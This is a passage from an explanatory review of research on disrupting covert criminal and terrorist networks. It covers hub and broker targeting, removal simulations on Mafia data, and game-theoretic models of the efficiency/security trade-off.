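# Resilience of Covert Criminal Networks to Targeted Arrests of Hubs and Brokers

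## Hubs, brokers and what it means to disrupt a network

Criminal network analysis studies illegal groups through the relations among their members. An analyst draws each member as a point and each relation as a line, and uses the pattern of lines to work out who holds the group together. Police can rarely arrest everyone at once, so they want to know which few arrests would damage the group most. Two kinds of member attract most of the attention: hubs, who have many direct ties, and brokers, who often have few ties but connect people or groups that would otherwise have little contact.

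For much of the twentieth century, researchers pictured organised crime as a bureaucracy with fixed ranks, so the obvious person to arrest was the boss. Ficara, Curreri and colleagues (2022), in *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption*, describe how researchers came, towards the century's end, to see it instead as a set of loosely structured relationships, mainly between patrons and clients. Lebert (2025), in *Using Social Network Analysis to Combat Organized Crime*, recalls Nigel Coles's 2001 complaint that the fixation on leaders had led researchers to underrate the intermediaries who move information and resources.

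### From case file to map

In a network map, each member is a node and each recorded relation between two members, such as a phone call or a joint crime, is a tie. Analysts must define nodes and ties before counting them.

Researchers seldom get to decide who counts as a member of a criminal network. Bright, Brewer and Morselli (2021), in *Using social network analysis to study crime*, reviewed 72 published studies that drew on criminal justice records, and found that the network often included only the people in the police or court file. Where the boundary is drawn affects the network's measured structure. Diviák (2022), in *Key aspects of covert networks data collection*, gives the example of the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. A map of the hijackers alone has an average of 2.84 ties per member. Adding their associates raises the average to 4.77 and cuts the longest distance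 between any two members from nine steps to seven.

Ties are harder to define. Police may arrest two people in the same place without either having planned anything with the other, and a phone call between cousins may have nothing to do with crime. Diviák warns against treating kinship as criminal cooperation and against merging different relations into one. In one corruption network, ties of collaboration and ties of resource transfer coincided in only 22% of cases. According to Bright and colleagues, even studies of "co-offending" count different things, with one using joint arrests and another using joint accusations.

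The type of record also limits what a researcher can count. Wiretap files contain the conversations that police thought relevant to a crime, so they show who communicated with whom, while surveillance reports show who met. Court files are narrower because they contain the evidence that mattered against particular defendants, though they often add detail on who did which job. Police intelligence has the broadest coverage and the loosest criteria for inclusion. The Canadian reports in the same review, for example, list business affiliates, friends and relatives alongside co-offenders. Records tend to become more accurate but narrower in scope as a case moves from suspicion to verdict.

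Berlusconi (2012), in *Do all the pieces matter?*, measured how the recorded network shrank over the course of an Italian investigation of a drug-trafficking group of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. The network had 182 people in the wiretap records, 146 in the arrest warrant and 89 in the judgment. Most of those who dropped out had a single tie. The recorded network also depends on the type of contact. For Operation Montagna, a Sicilian case that ended in 2007, researchers have one map of 101 suspects who met and another of 100 who telephoned. Only 47 people appear on both maps, and Lebert calculates that only about 11% of the ties do.

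### Sparrow's search for weak points

Gaps in the records affect whether police can find the right people to target, but the field still works from Sparrow's (1991) proposal for deciding who those people are. In *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence*, Sparrow argued that police should look for the structural vulnerabilities of a criminal organisation instead of just following each lead to its end. Analysts at the time usually drew Anacapa charts, link diagrams from a Californian firm of that name, and put whoever had the most known associates at the centre. Sparrow warned that this may only be the person police know most about, and that a central place on the chart then invites still more surveillance of them.

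Sparrow compared six measures of centrality from network theory and found the number of ties among the less useful for finding weak points. Sparrow preferred measures of how much communication passes through a person and of how much the network fragments without them. The second idea can be extended from one member to a cutset, a set of members whose joint removal splits the group or severs a supply line. Sparrow added that a police force's task is to find a manageable cutset within its own jurisdiction.

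Sparrow argues that the best targets are both central and hard to replace. Two members are substitutable if they have ties to exactly the same people. Arresting one of them achieves little, because the other already has every contact needed to take over. Sparrow quotes Lupsha, who wrote in 1980 that some analysts already suspected prosecutions of individuals merely "help to open the promotion ladder" inside organised crime.

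The paper surveyed concepts and did not follow any group through an arrest, so all this was only a hypothesis. Later researchers did not adopt its ranking of measures. *Sociometric network analysis in illicit drugs research* (Zakimi, Greer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 network studies from criminology, public health and drug policy and found that 72.2% used the count of direct ties, though many of these described a network without considering arrests.

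### A group of nine

A hypothetical network of nine people illustrates the measures. A, B, C and D all know one another, as do E, F, G and H. The ninth member, X, knows only A and E and is the only link between the two groups.

Degree centrality is the number of direct ties a member has. A has four (B, C, D and X), and so does E. X has two. Researchers often divide this count by the number of other members to compare groups of different sizes, which gives A a score of 4/8, or 0.5. On this measure, A and E are the hubs and X comes last.

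Betweenness centrality counts how often a member lies on the shortest paths between other members. X lies on every path between the two foursomes, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. A lies between B, C and D on one side and X, E, F, G and H on the other, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. B scores 0 because B's contacts all know one another. If a pair has several equally short paths, each counts as a fraction, but no pair in this group does. The measure assumes that messages and goods take the shortest route, which Lebert calls a strong assumption.

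Analysts estimate the effect of an arrest by deleting the member from the network and measuring the largest connected component, the biggest set of members who can still reach one another through ties. Before any arrest, it contains all nine members.

| Member removed | Degree | Betweenness | Largest connected component afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| A or E | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| B, C, D, F, G or H | 3 | 0 | 8 |

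X has the fewest ties of anyone in the example, yet arresting X does more damage than any other single arrest, which is the argument for targeting brokers. Hubs and brokers are less distinct in real networks. In both Montagna maps, the same suspect, number 18 in the data, has the highest degree and the highest betweenness.

The best choice of targets changes when police can make two arrests. Removing X and anyone else always leaves one foursome intact, so the largest component stays at four. Removing A and E leaves B, C and D in one piece, F, G and H in another, and X alone, so the largest component is three. The best single target is therefore not in the best pair, and police cannot build an ideal list by repeatedly picking the best remaining target. *Network disruption via continuous batch removal* defines the general task as finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal shrinks the largest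 component the most. This problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every large case quickly. A common shortcut is to rank members by degree or betweenness and work down the list.

### What happens after the arrest

So far we have assumed that members form no new ties after an arrest. But if police arrest X and A and E then get in touch, that one new tie reconnects all eight remaining members.

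Global efficiency, another common measure, averages the inverse of the distance over all pairs of members, counting zero for any pair that cannot reach each other. The group starts at 0.60, drops to 0.43 without X, and rises to 0.68 once A and E are in contact, because messages no longer need the extra step through X. By this measure, the smaller group is better connected than the original. *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* reports something similar from simulations on a real street gang's network, which grew more compact in the long run. The new tie may also make the group less secure, since A and E can now give each other away. This is a small example of the efficiency/security trade-off, in which the ties that help a covert group coordinate also expose its members.

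Resilience combines robustness, which is how much of a network's structure or activity survives the immediate loss of members, and recovery, which is the subsequent replacement of lost members, ties or functions. The group of nine has poor robustness to the loss of X but excellent recovery if A and E find each other. The literature does not always use these terms this way. CREST's *Social networks and resilience* notes that "network resilience" usually refers to how far removing a few nodes or ties would alter the structure, which is robustness alone. By contrast, *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* (2020) also counts a network's ability to reorganise after a police raid.

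The map doesn't show whether A and E will find each other. X may have kept them from knowing about each other, or A may have had E's number for years and never needed it. One group could therefore recover in a day while another with an identical map never recovers. Speed also matters. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence network* explains that a network needs time after an attack to settle into a new pattern, and that if police could strike again within that time, they could treat the network as fixed. The Brazilian data are a single snapshot, so they can't show how long the network takes to settle.

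A map of ties also leaves out what people can do. Suppose the nine make methamphetamine and only B knows how to cook it. B's betweenness is zero, so arresting B leaves the other eight connected, but they can no longer make the drug. Choosing X for their position is social capital targeting, while choosing B for a scarce skill, role or resource is human capital targeting. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) compares the two in simulations. Its social capital targets are chosen by betweenness, degree or membership of a cutset, and its human capital targets are people who hold money or precursor chemicals. For a mafia family, Ficara and colleagues use roles instead: soldiers, the caporegimes who command crews of them, and the entrepreneurs who help the family win public contracts.

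The division between human capital and network position is not clean. Within each role, Ficara and colleagues remove the best-connected person first, so their human capital strategies also depend on position. Some people are also valuable for both. *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* cites Spapens's finding that brokers in Dutch ecstasy production also brought human capital to the trade. If X had been the one who knew where to buy the chemicals, a new tie between A and E would restore contact but not production.

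### Four results that go by one name

Researchers use the word "disruption" for at least four different results, and an arrest can produce one without the others.

The largest connected component measures one kind of disruption, fragmentation. *Disrupting drive-by download networks on Twitter* borrows Gerdes's distinction between breaking a network's connections and lowering its efficiency. Both concern structure, and a researcher can calculate both from a map alone, which probably explains some of their popularity. Campana, a criminologist at Cambridge, cautions against relying too heavily on structural measures and asks for qualitative evidence alongside them.

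A fall in criminal output, meaning fewer deals, smaller shipments or less money, is different from damage to a network's structure. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulate attacks on an online drug market and count the lost transactions and buyers. Structural damage and lost output don't always occur together. If each foursome cooks and sells its own supply, arresting X splits the group but prevents few sales, whereas arresting a cook who can't be replaced stops sales but leaves the group connected.

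A group can also end, meaning that its members stop working together under any arrangement. A bad year does not count as an end, and it can be hard to tell when a group has ended. If E, F, G and H find a new supplier after X's arrest, one observer may conclude that the old group survived and another that a new group replaced it.

Disruption can, lastly, mean a smaller market, which is presumably what the public cares about. *Untangling the Spider's Web*, a commentary from the security think tank RUSI, discusses Operation Desert Light, in which police in Europe and the United Arab Emirates made 49 arrests and seized over 33 tonnes of drugs. The target was an alliance of traffickers that reportedly controlled a third of Europe's cocaine trade. Even if such an alliance ended completely, the supply of cocaine would fall only if others failed to take over its routes and customers. The commentary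 notes that pressure in one area can push trafficking into another, which is known as the balloon effect.

Most removal studies measure fragmentation, but most police forces want one of the other three. An arrest that fragments the mapped network will reduce crime only if the pieces needed one another and cannot reconnect or find substitutes. Studies therefore need to test whether a loss of structure leads to a lasting loss of activity, which cannot be determined from the map alone.

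## Theories of how covert groups trade efficiency for security

A covert group can prepare for arrests by limiting who knows whom, but this slows coordination. Theories of covert structure are attempts to explain how groups make this trade-off, and therefore whom police should expect to find at the centre.

### Trust and prior ties

In a 1981 paper, the sociologist Bonnie Erickson defined a secret society as a lasting pattern of relationships that links people in secret activities, and argued that people who run serious risks recruit those they already trust. A secret group therefore grows along existing friendships, family ties and working relationships, and much of its shape comes from the community around it.

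*Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014), a review of this literature, describes Erickson's comparison of cases including the Auschwitz underground and a circle of marijuana users in Cheltenham. Recruitment in Auschwitz was centrally controlled and the resulting network was centralised, while the marijuana users had no such control and their network was decentralised.

Prior ties matter for recovery because they survive an arrest, whether or not police recorded them. Oliver found little empirical testing of the claim that prior ties make covert groups more resilient, though many authors repeat it.

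### Time-to-task

Morselli, Giguère and Petit gave the trade-off its best-known form in *The efficiency/security trade-off in criminal networks* (2007). They explained it through time-to-task, the time a group can let pass between one action and the next. Drug importers want quick and repeated profits, so suppliers, carriers and buyers have to keep communicating. A terrorist cell can wait months or years for a single attack, and one leak can ruin it. Morselli and colleagues therefore expected profit-driven groups to accept more contact and terrorist cells to keep their ties few, even if messages then took longer to arrive.

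*A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2020) summarises a comparison of the 11 September network with a Canadian drug-trafficking network. The terrorist network had fewer connections, longer average distances and nobody in a central position, while the traffickers clustered around a well-connected core. People in supporting roles linked distant members of the terrorist network, whereas each of the traffickers' helpers was attached to a single person in the core.

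This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one network of each kind. Some of the contrast may also come from the sources, since the hijackers' network was mapped from press reports and the traffickers' from police wiretaps.

### The Lindelauf model

*The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) quantifies the trade-off between efficiency and security. It gives a connected network g, with n members and m ties, one score for communication and another for secrecy.

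The information measure is I(g) = n(n − 1) / T(g), where n is the number of members and T(g) is the sum of the shortest distances between them, counting each pair once in each direction. I(g) equals 1 if every member is tied directly to every other, and falls as messages need more steps.

The secrecy measure, S(g) = Σ αᵢuᵢ, is the expected fraction of the group that stays hidden after the authorities expose one member. The sum is over all members, where αᵢ is the probability that member i is the one exposed and uᵢ is the fraction of the group that stays hidden if so.

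The best network has the highest product of secrecy and information, μ(g) = S(g) × I(g), so a group that neglects either goal entirely scores zero. The product comes from bargaining theory. *Terrorist Network* (Nasution and Elfida, 2013) describes two agents, one responsible for secrecy and the other for information, who must agree on a structure.

In the simplest scenario, every member is equally likely to be exposed, so αᵢ = 1/n. When a member is exposed, the authorities detect each of that member's ties with probability p. If member i has dᵢ ties, the authorities find p dᵢ other people on average, so uᵢ = 1 − (p dᵢ + 1)/n. Averaging uᵢ over all members gives S(g) = (n² − n − 2pm)/n².

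Five people can be connected in a star, a ring or a complete graph, among other ways. In a star, one hub has a tie to each of the other four, who have no ties among themselves. In a ring, everyone has two neighbours. In a complete graph, everyone has a tie to everyone else.

- The star has four pairs at distance one and six at distance two. The distances add up to 16, or 32 counting both directions, so I = 20/32 = 0.625. With four ties, S = (20 − 8p)/25.
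- The ring has five pairs at each distance, so T = 30 and I = 20/30 = 0.667. With five ties, S = (20 − 10p)/25.
- In the complete graph all ten pairs are at distance one, so T = 20 and I = 1. With ten ties, S = (20 − 20p)/25.

The table shows secrecy, with the product in brackets. Its last column uses a different rule for exposure, explained below.

| Structure | Information | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Exposure by centrality |
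|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.625 | 0.74 (0.46) | 0.64 (0.40) | 0.54 (0.34) | 0.37 (0.23) |
| Ring | 0.667 | 0.72 (0.48) | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.48 (0.32) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Complete | 1 | 0.64 (0.64) | 0.40 (0.40) | 0.16 (0.16) | 0 (0) |

When detection is unlikely (p < 0.5), the complete graph is best because extra ties add little risk. All three structures perform equally well at p = 0.5. Above that, the star is best because it connects everyone with the fewest possible ties while keeping paths short. Nasution and Elfida restate the general result that the best structure changes from the complete graph to the star at p = 0.5 for a group of any size.

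The assumption that all members are equally likely to be exposed favors networks built around a hub. *R/secrecy.R*, a software implementation of the formulas, explains that it suits the early phase of an operation, before anyone's position has made them conspicuous. For later phases, Lindelauf and colleagues set αᵢ = (dᵢ + 1)/(2m + n), so that better-connected members are more likely to be exposed, and assume that the authorities detect every tie of an exposed member. The star's hub now has a 5/13 chance of exposure instead of 1/5, and its exposure reveals the whole group, so the ring outperforms the star. Over all possible networks, Lindelauf and colleagues find that a reinforced ring or a wheel is best in this scenario. For groups of 25 and 40, *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes the approximate optima as cellular structures.

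The effect of more interception on a group's ideal structure depends on how police choose their first target. It favours a structure centred on a hub if they are equally likely to start with any member, but a less centralised one if they tend to start with the most visible member.

The model has a serious gap for studying arrests because S(g) counts the people who remain hidden, whether or not they can still reach one another. If police remove the hub of a five-person star but detect none of its ties, the other four stay hidden but are isolated from one another. A star can therefore be optimal under the model even though no structure is less robust to the loss of one member.

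Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers studied removals directly in *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2011). They generated 500,000 random networks of 100 people, chose the one with the highest product under the centrality rule, and reported that such networks withstand attacks on their best-connected members. I would expect this result given their search method.

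Each possible tie in the random networks existed with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so a typical member had at least 30 contacts and nobody stood out as a hub. The result is therefore weak evidence about sparse groups that depend on a few people.

*On heterogeneous covert networks* (2009), by the same authors, tests the framework on the Jemaah Islamiyah cell that bombed Bali in 2002 and finds that it explains most aspects of the cell. According to Nasution and Elfida, everyone in the bomb-making team was connected to everyone else in it, the same was true of the support team, and a command team visited both. However, nobody measured the plotters' risk of detection, so this is a loose fit to one case. The paper also lets some contacts be riskier than others and concludes that the riskiest should go to the pair with the fewest connections to everyone else, which means the most incriminating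 exchange may take place at the edge of the network.

### Letting the authorities respond

Lindelauf and colleagues treat the detection rule as fixed. In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) instead model an authority that chooses how to spread its detection budget, knowing that the group will reorganise in response.

In one model, each member of a covert group holds compromising information about themselves, such as their identity or whereabouts. If Ann gives hers to Bob, Bob can punish her for failing to cooperate, which makes her more reliable. Ties therefore help enforce cooperation as well as carry communication, but if the authority catches Bob, it also catches Ann.

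Their four-person example shows how cells and hierarchies arise. A and B each have a 1/4 chance of being caught independently, and C and D each have a higher chance, β. Making a member reliable is worth 1 to the group and losing a member costs 2. A and B, the safest pair, exchange information with each other. C can then confide in D, which exposes C to D's risk of β, or in the A–B pair, which exposes C to the chance that police catch at least one of them:

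1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16.

If β is below 7/16, C and D do better to pair up, and the group consists of two "binary cells" that know nothing about each other. If β is above 7/16, C and D both confide in the A–B pair, the two people police are least likely to catch, and that pair becomes the information hub of a hierarchy.

The authority in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model aims to reduce cooperation. If watching everyone equally deters members from sharing any information, it should do that. If equal scrutiny instead produces binary cells, they show that the authority does better by ignoring one member completely and watching the rest equally. The others then organise around the unwatched member, who becomes the hub of a hierarchy that is strictly less efficient than the cells.

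In the other version of Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, the chance of detection rises with a member's criminal activity, as when police look for drug deals. The best structure can then be a hierarchy whose hub commits no crimes and so stays undetected, or binary cells if each person's contribution is valuable enough. Baccara and Bar-Isaac compare this hierarchy to the Mafia, whose leaders reportedly kept out of day-to-day crime, and link targeted monitoring of individuals to terrorist cells. Their evidence for both is anecdotal. Their policy advice also assumes that members know how closely police are watching each of them, but real members can only guess.

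Bloch and colleagues model a leader who builds a network of n positions, which the authority can see, and then hides in one of them while the authority picks one to inspect. The inspection exposes that position and all its neighbours, so the leader is caught if hiding in any of them. The inspected position is removed from the network whether or not the leader is caught. A leader who escapes gets a payoff that grows with the number of people still reachable, and one who is caught incurs a penalty.

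Bloch and colleagues prove that the best network takes one of two forms, possibly with some isolated members. In one, a cycle runs through all the connected members, at least a third of whom have only two neighbours. In a plain cycle of n positions, each inspection covers three positions, so the leader is caught with probability 3/n and otherwise can still reach all n − 1 remaining positions.

The other form has a core and a periphery. Half the members form a core that stays connected if any one of its members is removed, and each of the other half has a single tie to a different core member. The leader hides at a random position in the periphery, and the authority inspects a random core member. The chance of capture falls to 2/n, but if the leader escapes, only n − 2 members remain connected, because removing a core member also cuts off that member's peripheral contact.

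In a group of 12, the cycle gives the leader a 25% chance of capture and leaves 11 positions if the leader escapes. The core-periphery network lowers the chance of capture to 17% but leaves only 10 positions. If each remaining position is worth 1 and capture carries no extra penalty, the leader's expected payoff is 8.25 in the cycle and 8.33 in the core-periphery network. A penalty for capture increases the core-periphery network's advantage. The cycle is better only if keeping more of the group intact is worth disproportionately more, for example if the group's value grows with the square of its size and the penalty is small.

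The leader of the core-periphery network has one tie and a betweenness of zero. The leader would therefore rank at the bottom on either measure without doing anything further to manipulate it.

### Do real groups look like this?

Baker and Faulkner's 1993 study of price-fixing in the American heavy electrical equipment industry is a useful test because it covers three conspiracies with a similar need for secrecy. In the 1950s, manufacturers including General Electric and Westinghouse fixed the prices of switchgear, transformers and turbines. According to *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, decisions about switchgear and transformers were fairly routine, while turbines required participants to process much more information.

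Baker and Faulkner found that the turbine conspiracy, which had the most complicated work, was the most centralised, whereas theories of legal business would lead us to expect complicated work to be decentralised. The other two conspiracies also needed secrecy but had a looser, two-tier structure with a buffer between levels of command. Oliver gives the densities of the three networks, meaning the share of possible ties that existed, as 23.3%, 32.4% and 35.5%. Baker and Faulkner took these densities as evidence against the idea that secret networks must be sparse.

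The convictions also don't fit simple theories well. Being central to a conspiracy raised the probability of a guilty verdict most, which supports the assumption that exposure follows centrality, since a person with many contacts has many potential witnesses. Taking part in a decentralised conspiracy had the next largest effect, although decentralisation is supposed to protect people. Top executives were at greater risk in the centralised turbine conspiracy, and middle managers were at greater risk too. These results concern who was convicted after the conspiracies came to light, so we cannot infer from them which structure was best at avoiding discovery.

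The contrast between terrorists and criminals has not held up consistently either. Demiroz and Kapucu's study of Ergenekon, which Turkish prosecutors treated as a terrorist organisation, found a clear core and periphery, the pattern that Morselli and colleagues associated with profit-driven crime. Helfstein and Wright found that six terrorist attack networks grew denser over time. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization*, these cells became more cohesive as they prepared to strike and seem to have done little to reorganise for secrecy. This is evidence against a fixed contrast between types of group, but it fits the time-to-task explanation, because a cell a week from its attack needs to coordinate as much as a drug crew does.

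A more basic objection is that researchers can read the same structure as a sign of either efficiency or security. A dense group can pass messages quickly, but its members can also vouch for and watch one another. Centralisation is similarly ambiguous, because a hub speeds up coordination but can also keep the other members from knowing one another. Oliver lists researchers who expect greater risk to increase density and others who expect it to reduce density, and finds the same split over centralisation. If both outcomes count as support for the trade-off, observing one of them does not test the theory.

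Researchers also lack an agreed threshold for "sparse". Oliver cites one covert network with a density of 9% and another study that called 43% high. Comparisons between groups of different sizes are especially likely to mislead. If people average three ties each, density is 33% in a group of ten and 3% in a group of 100, even if both groups are equally cautious. Structural measures alone cannot settle the matter, even in larger collections of cases such as the 34 studies of drug networks in Bichler, Malm and Cooper's 2017 systematic review. Researchers also need to know what risks members faced and what they were trying to do.

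It is also unclear whether anyone designs these networks. Oliver points out that authors often write as if members could see the whole structure and rearrange it, without evidence that they can. Selection could explain some of the apparent design, since groups that leak a lot of information tend not to last. But most network maps come from police cases, which over-represent the groups that were caught. Erickson's explanation, which requires neither foresight nor selection, is that the network forms as people work with those they trust.

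### Expendable hubs and moving targets

The strategic models give police a reason to doubt that the most visible member is the most valuable target. In the 12-person core-periphery network, arresting a core member leaves ten of the other eleven connected. The arrest may still be worthwhile, because it exposes that person's contacts and gives police a one-in-six chance of finding the leader. In that case, police lose most of the arrest's value if they don't act on the information it provides.

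A hub may also have a ready substitute. *Zero-inflated stochastic block modeling of efficiency-security tradeoffs in weighted criminal networks* (2024) analyses attendance at a Mafia organisation's summits to find groups of members with similar patterns of connection. It treats redundancy among members as a source of resilience, alongside the balance between contact and concealment. This resembles Sparrow's idea of substitutability, though similar attendance at meetings does not prove that one member can do another's job.

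Police pressure can also change the structure that police are trying to exploit. *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) describes a network that decentralised under intense targeting. *Leaderless covert networks* (2013) cites Mexican cartels that broke into smaller units, and notes that leaders are very hard to identify from the structure of a flat network. A ranking of targets may therefore be out of date by the second round of arrests. Decentralising also weakens the group's coordination, and factions may turn on one another, as when ISIS grew out of al-Qaeda's network and became its rival. How well a group absorbs arrests may depend on its initial balance of efficiency and security. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) finds that different balances lead to different paths of resilience.

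If cells add ties as they prepare to act, police who wait can expose more people at once. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* reports a proposal to exploit this by fostering a false sense of security and then moving against the entire cell instead of its hubs. But the added ties are also a sign that the cell is preparing to attack, so police who wait to identify more members risk acting too late.

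## Removal tests on fixed maps of criminal networks

The simplest way to test whether hubs or brokers hold a group together is to delete them from a map of a real group and see who remains connected. Researchers have done this with Sicilian Mafia families, a national police database and a dark-web forum. One network breaks up after losing 2% of its members, while another stays connected until about 60% are removed.

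### How a removal test works

A removal test repeats a few steps:

1. Measure the largest connected component of the complete network.
2. Rank the members by degree, betweenness or some other measure.
3. Remove the member at the top of the ranking, or the top few together, along with all their ties.
4. Measure the largest connected component again, as a share of its original size.
5. Recalculate the ranking for the remaining members, or keep the old one, and return to step 3.

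An adaptive test recalculates the ranking as people are removed, while a non-adaptive test keeps the first one. Recalculating matters because each arrest changes the positions of the people who remain. In the group of nine, A's betweenness drops from 15 to zero once X is gone. Police who still use the first ranking will arrest A for a role A no longer has.

How many people to remove at a time is a separate choice from whether removal is adaptive, but the terms for the two tend to overlap. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (Requião da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) uses "sequential" to mean adaptive, while *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* uses it to mean arresting one person at a time instead of several in a raid.

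A test produces a curve of the largest component's size against the number of removals. Researchers often reduce the curve to a robustness score, R = (1/N) Σ L(i)/N, where N is the number of members and L(i) is the size of the largest component after i removals. The score is close to zero for a star that loses its hub first and close to 0.5 for a complete graph. A lower score means that the strategy breaks the network faster. Another summary is the number of removals needed to shrink the largest component below a target size.

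These summaries can favour different strategies. In the group of nine, removing people by betweenness takes out X, A and E, which leaves largest components of 4, 4 and 3. Removing people by degree takes out A, E and then anyone else in the foursomes, which leaves 5, 3 and 3. Betweenness is ahead after one arrest and degree after two, but they have the same average over three. In *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared dismantling methods on artificial and communication networks and found that the two kinds of summary mostly agreed but ranked some pairs of methods in opposite order.

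The size of the largest component also doesn't reflect how the people outside it are connected. A network that breaks into two groups of 40 gets the same score as one that breaks into a group of 40 and 40 isolated people, although the first probably has more capacity for crime. *Identification of Authoritative Nodes and Dismantling of Illicit Networks* (2025) proposes a score that counts components of every size, with weights based on surveys of how much people think each size matters.

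### Why the perfect list is out of reach

*Network dismantling* (2016) proves that finding the smallest set of targets is NP-hard. The proof starts from vertex cover, a problem already known to be hard, in which the goal is to find the smallest set of members that includes at least one end of every tie. Removing such a set deletes every tie and isolates everyone who is left, so if police want no two people to remain connected, dismantling and vertex cover are the same problem.

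Adding dummy members extends the proof to cases where police accept larger components, of up to C people. Each real member is given C − 1 dummies, which have no other ties. If police remove a vertex cover, each surviving real member is connected only to their own dummies, in a component of exactly C. If two real members who share a tie both survive, they and their dummies form a connected group of 2C, which is too large. Police gain nothing by removing a dummy instead of the real member it is attached to. Anyone who could always dismantle the enlarged network with the fewest removals could therefore also solve vertex cover on the original.

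This result concerns the worst case, and criminal maps are small, but the number of possible sets of people to remove still grows very quickly with the size of the set. A network of 134 people contains about 12.8 million different sets of four and more than 10²³ sets of twenty. *Network disruption via continuous batch removal* reports a search that tried every possible batch at each step on a Mafia network of this size. The search took about eight minutes with batches of three people and about three and a half hours with batches of four, while ranking by betweenness took about a tenth of a second.

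Even that search picks the best batch at each step without looking ahead. With single arrests, it did slightly worse over the first 20% of removals (0.2569) than a rule that needs less computation (0.2566).

The researchers then limited the search to people near the top of three lists: members ranked by degree, members ranked by betweenness, and members whose removal would split a component. The narrower search took less than half a second and did almost as well with batches of two or three. With batches of four, it lost most of its advantage over simple rankings.

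### The same people with different ties

*Network Structure and Resilience of Mafia Syndicates* (Agreste, Catanese and colleagues, 2015) uses ten years of judicial documents to draw two maps of Mafia groups in northern Sicily. The contact network has 1,716 people and 8,481 ties, each joining two people who called each other. The crime network has 104 people and 2,596 ties, each joining two people who took part in the same offence or had some other link that investigators had found, such as a joint bank transaction. All but six of the 104 also appear in the contact network.

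Agreste and colleagues ranked the members of each network once by each measure, then removed up to 25% of them. In the contact network, removing fewer than 5% of members by degree destroyed the connected core. It took removing 15–20% when members were ranked by betweenness or by closeness, which measures how short a member's paths to everyone else are.

Removing the highest-ranked people did little damage to the crime network, whichever ranking was used. Removing the top 5% shrank its core by 4.76%, about the share of people removed, so practically nobody else lost contact with the group.

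The difference comes from how the ties are distributed. In the contact network, a few people hold a large share of the ties, and the average member has about ten. In the crime network, the average member has ties to about fifty people, nearly half of its members.

Some of that density comes from how ties are defined. A phone call connects two people, but a crime with ten participants connects each of them to the other nine, creating 45 ties. Meetings have the same effect. In the Montagna data, the probability that two of a person's contacts are also tied to each other averages 0.70 for meetings and 0.10 for phone calls. A map of joint crimes or meetings therefore tends to look robust whether or not its members could easily keep passing messages after a colleague's arrest.

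The two networks also differ in size. Five percent of the contact network is about 86 people, nearly as many as the entire crime network. Almost everyone in the crime network also appears in the contact network, but only seven pairs of people have a tie in both. Agreste and colleagues think that members avoided calling one another and used intermediaries without criminal records. If so, the hubs of the contact network include many people whom police would struggle to charge.

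Recalculating the ranking after each arrest appeared to make the crime network much more fragile. Agreste and colleagues report that removing the top 5% this way would reduce its core "up to 65%". A fall of 65% is impossible, so they may have meant that the core fell to 65% of its original size. A 65% fall would leave no component larger than 36 people, and the 99 remaining people could have at most 1,611 ties among them. The five people removed could account for at most another 505, which leaves 480 of the recorded ties unexplained. A fall to 65% would still be much more damage than the non-adaptive ranking caused, and it is plausible for a network that consists of two clans joined by a few lieutenants.

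### Position and rank

A police force might prefer to choose targets by role, and the Montagna investigation recorded roles for most suspects. Ficara and colleagues compared seven strategies on the meeting and phone maps: three rankings by position (degree, betweenness and closeness), three roles (caporegimes, soldiers and entrepreneurs) and random removal. Betweenness did best, and all three position rankings had broken up both networks by about the twentieth removal. Among the role-based strategies, only targeting caporegimes came close. The paper is inconsistent on whether removing soldiers or entrepreneurs was any better than removing people at random.

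The success of the caporegime strategy is weaker evidence for targeting by role than it seems. Ficara and colleagues repeated the test on artificial networks in which new members prefer to attach to people who already have many ties. They removed the nodes with the same degree rank as the real caporegimes, and this worked about as well as the rankings by position. They took this as a sign that they had correctly identified the caporegimes in the model. But nodes in the model have no roles, so the more natural conclusion is that the real caporegimes were good targets because they had many ties.

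The comparison was also biased against roles, because all three of its outcome measures concern connection, not the loss of a scarce skill.

In this case, police would often have reached the same people either way. The batch-removal researchers merged the two Montagna maps and removed people three at a time. Under each of the three strategies whose targets they listed, five of the first six removed were clan members in leadership roles, although only 13 of the 134 people had such roles. However, the type of tie again affects who is visible. The meeting map includes four bosses and the phone map includes none, so no ranking of callers could have found them.

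### Single arrests and raids

*Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* tested removing people one at a time and in blocks of five from the Montagna meeting map, which has 256 ties, and phone map, which has 124. It ranked people by degree, betweenness, Katz centrality, which counts chains of contacts of every length, and collective influence, which combines a person's ties with those of people nearby. Betweenness was the best guide for breaking up the network, and Katz centrality was the worst. Removing the top 5% by betweenness, or about five people, cut the largest component by up to 70%. Counting how often each pair met or called made little difference, because most pairs had only one recorded contact.

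Raids did about as much damage as single arrests in these tests. This is unsurprising because police use raids partly to stop the remaining members from regrouping between arrests, and a fixed map leaves out regrouping. On such a map, the two methods differ only in whether police update their ranking of members after every arrest or after every fifth.

That difference can still affect which ranking works best. The batch-removal study tested batches of one to four people on the merged network of 134 people and 320 ties, recalculating the ranking after each batch. It also tested choosing targets only from the largest remaining component, a restriction that might apply to police with limited resources. The table gives robustness scores over the first 20% of removals, where a lower score means a more effective attack. The last column gives the scores for a search through every possible batch.

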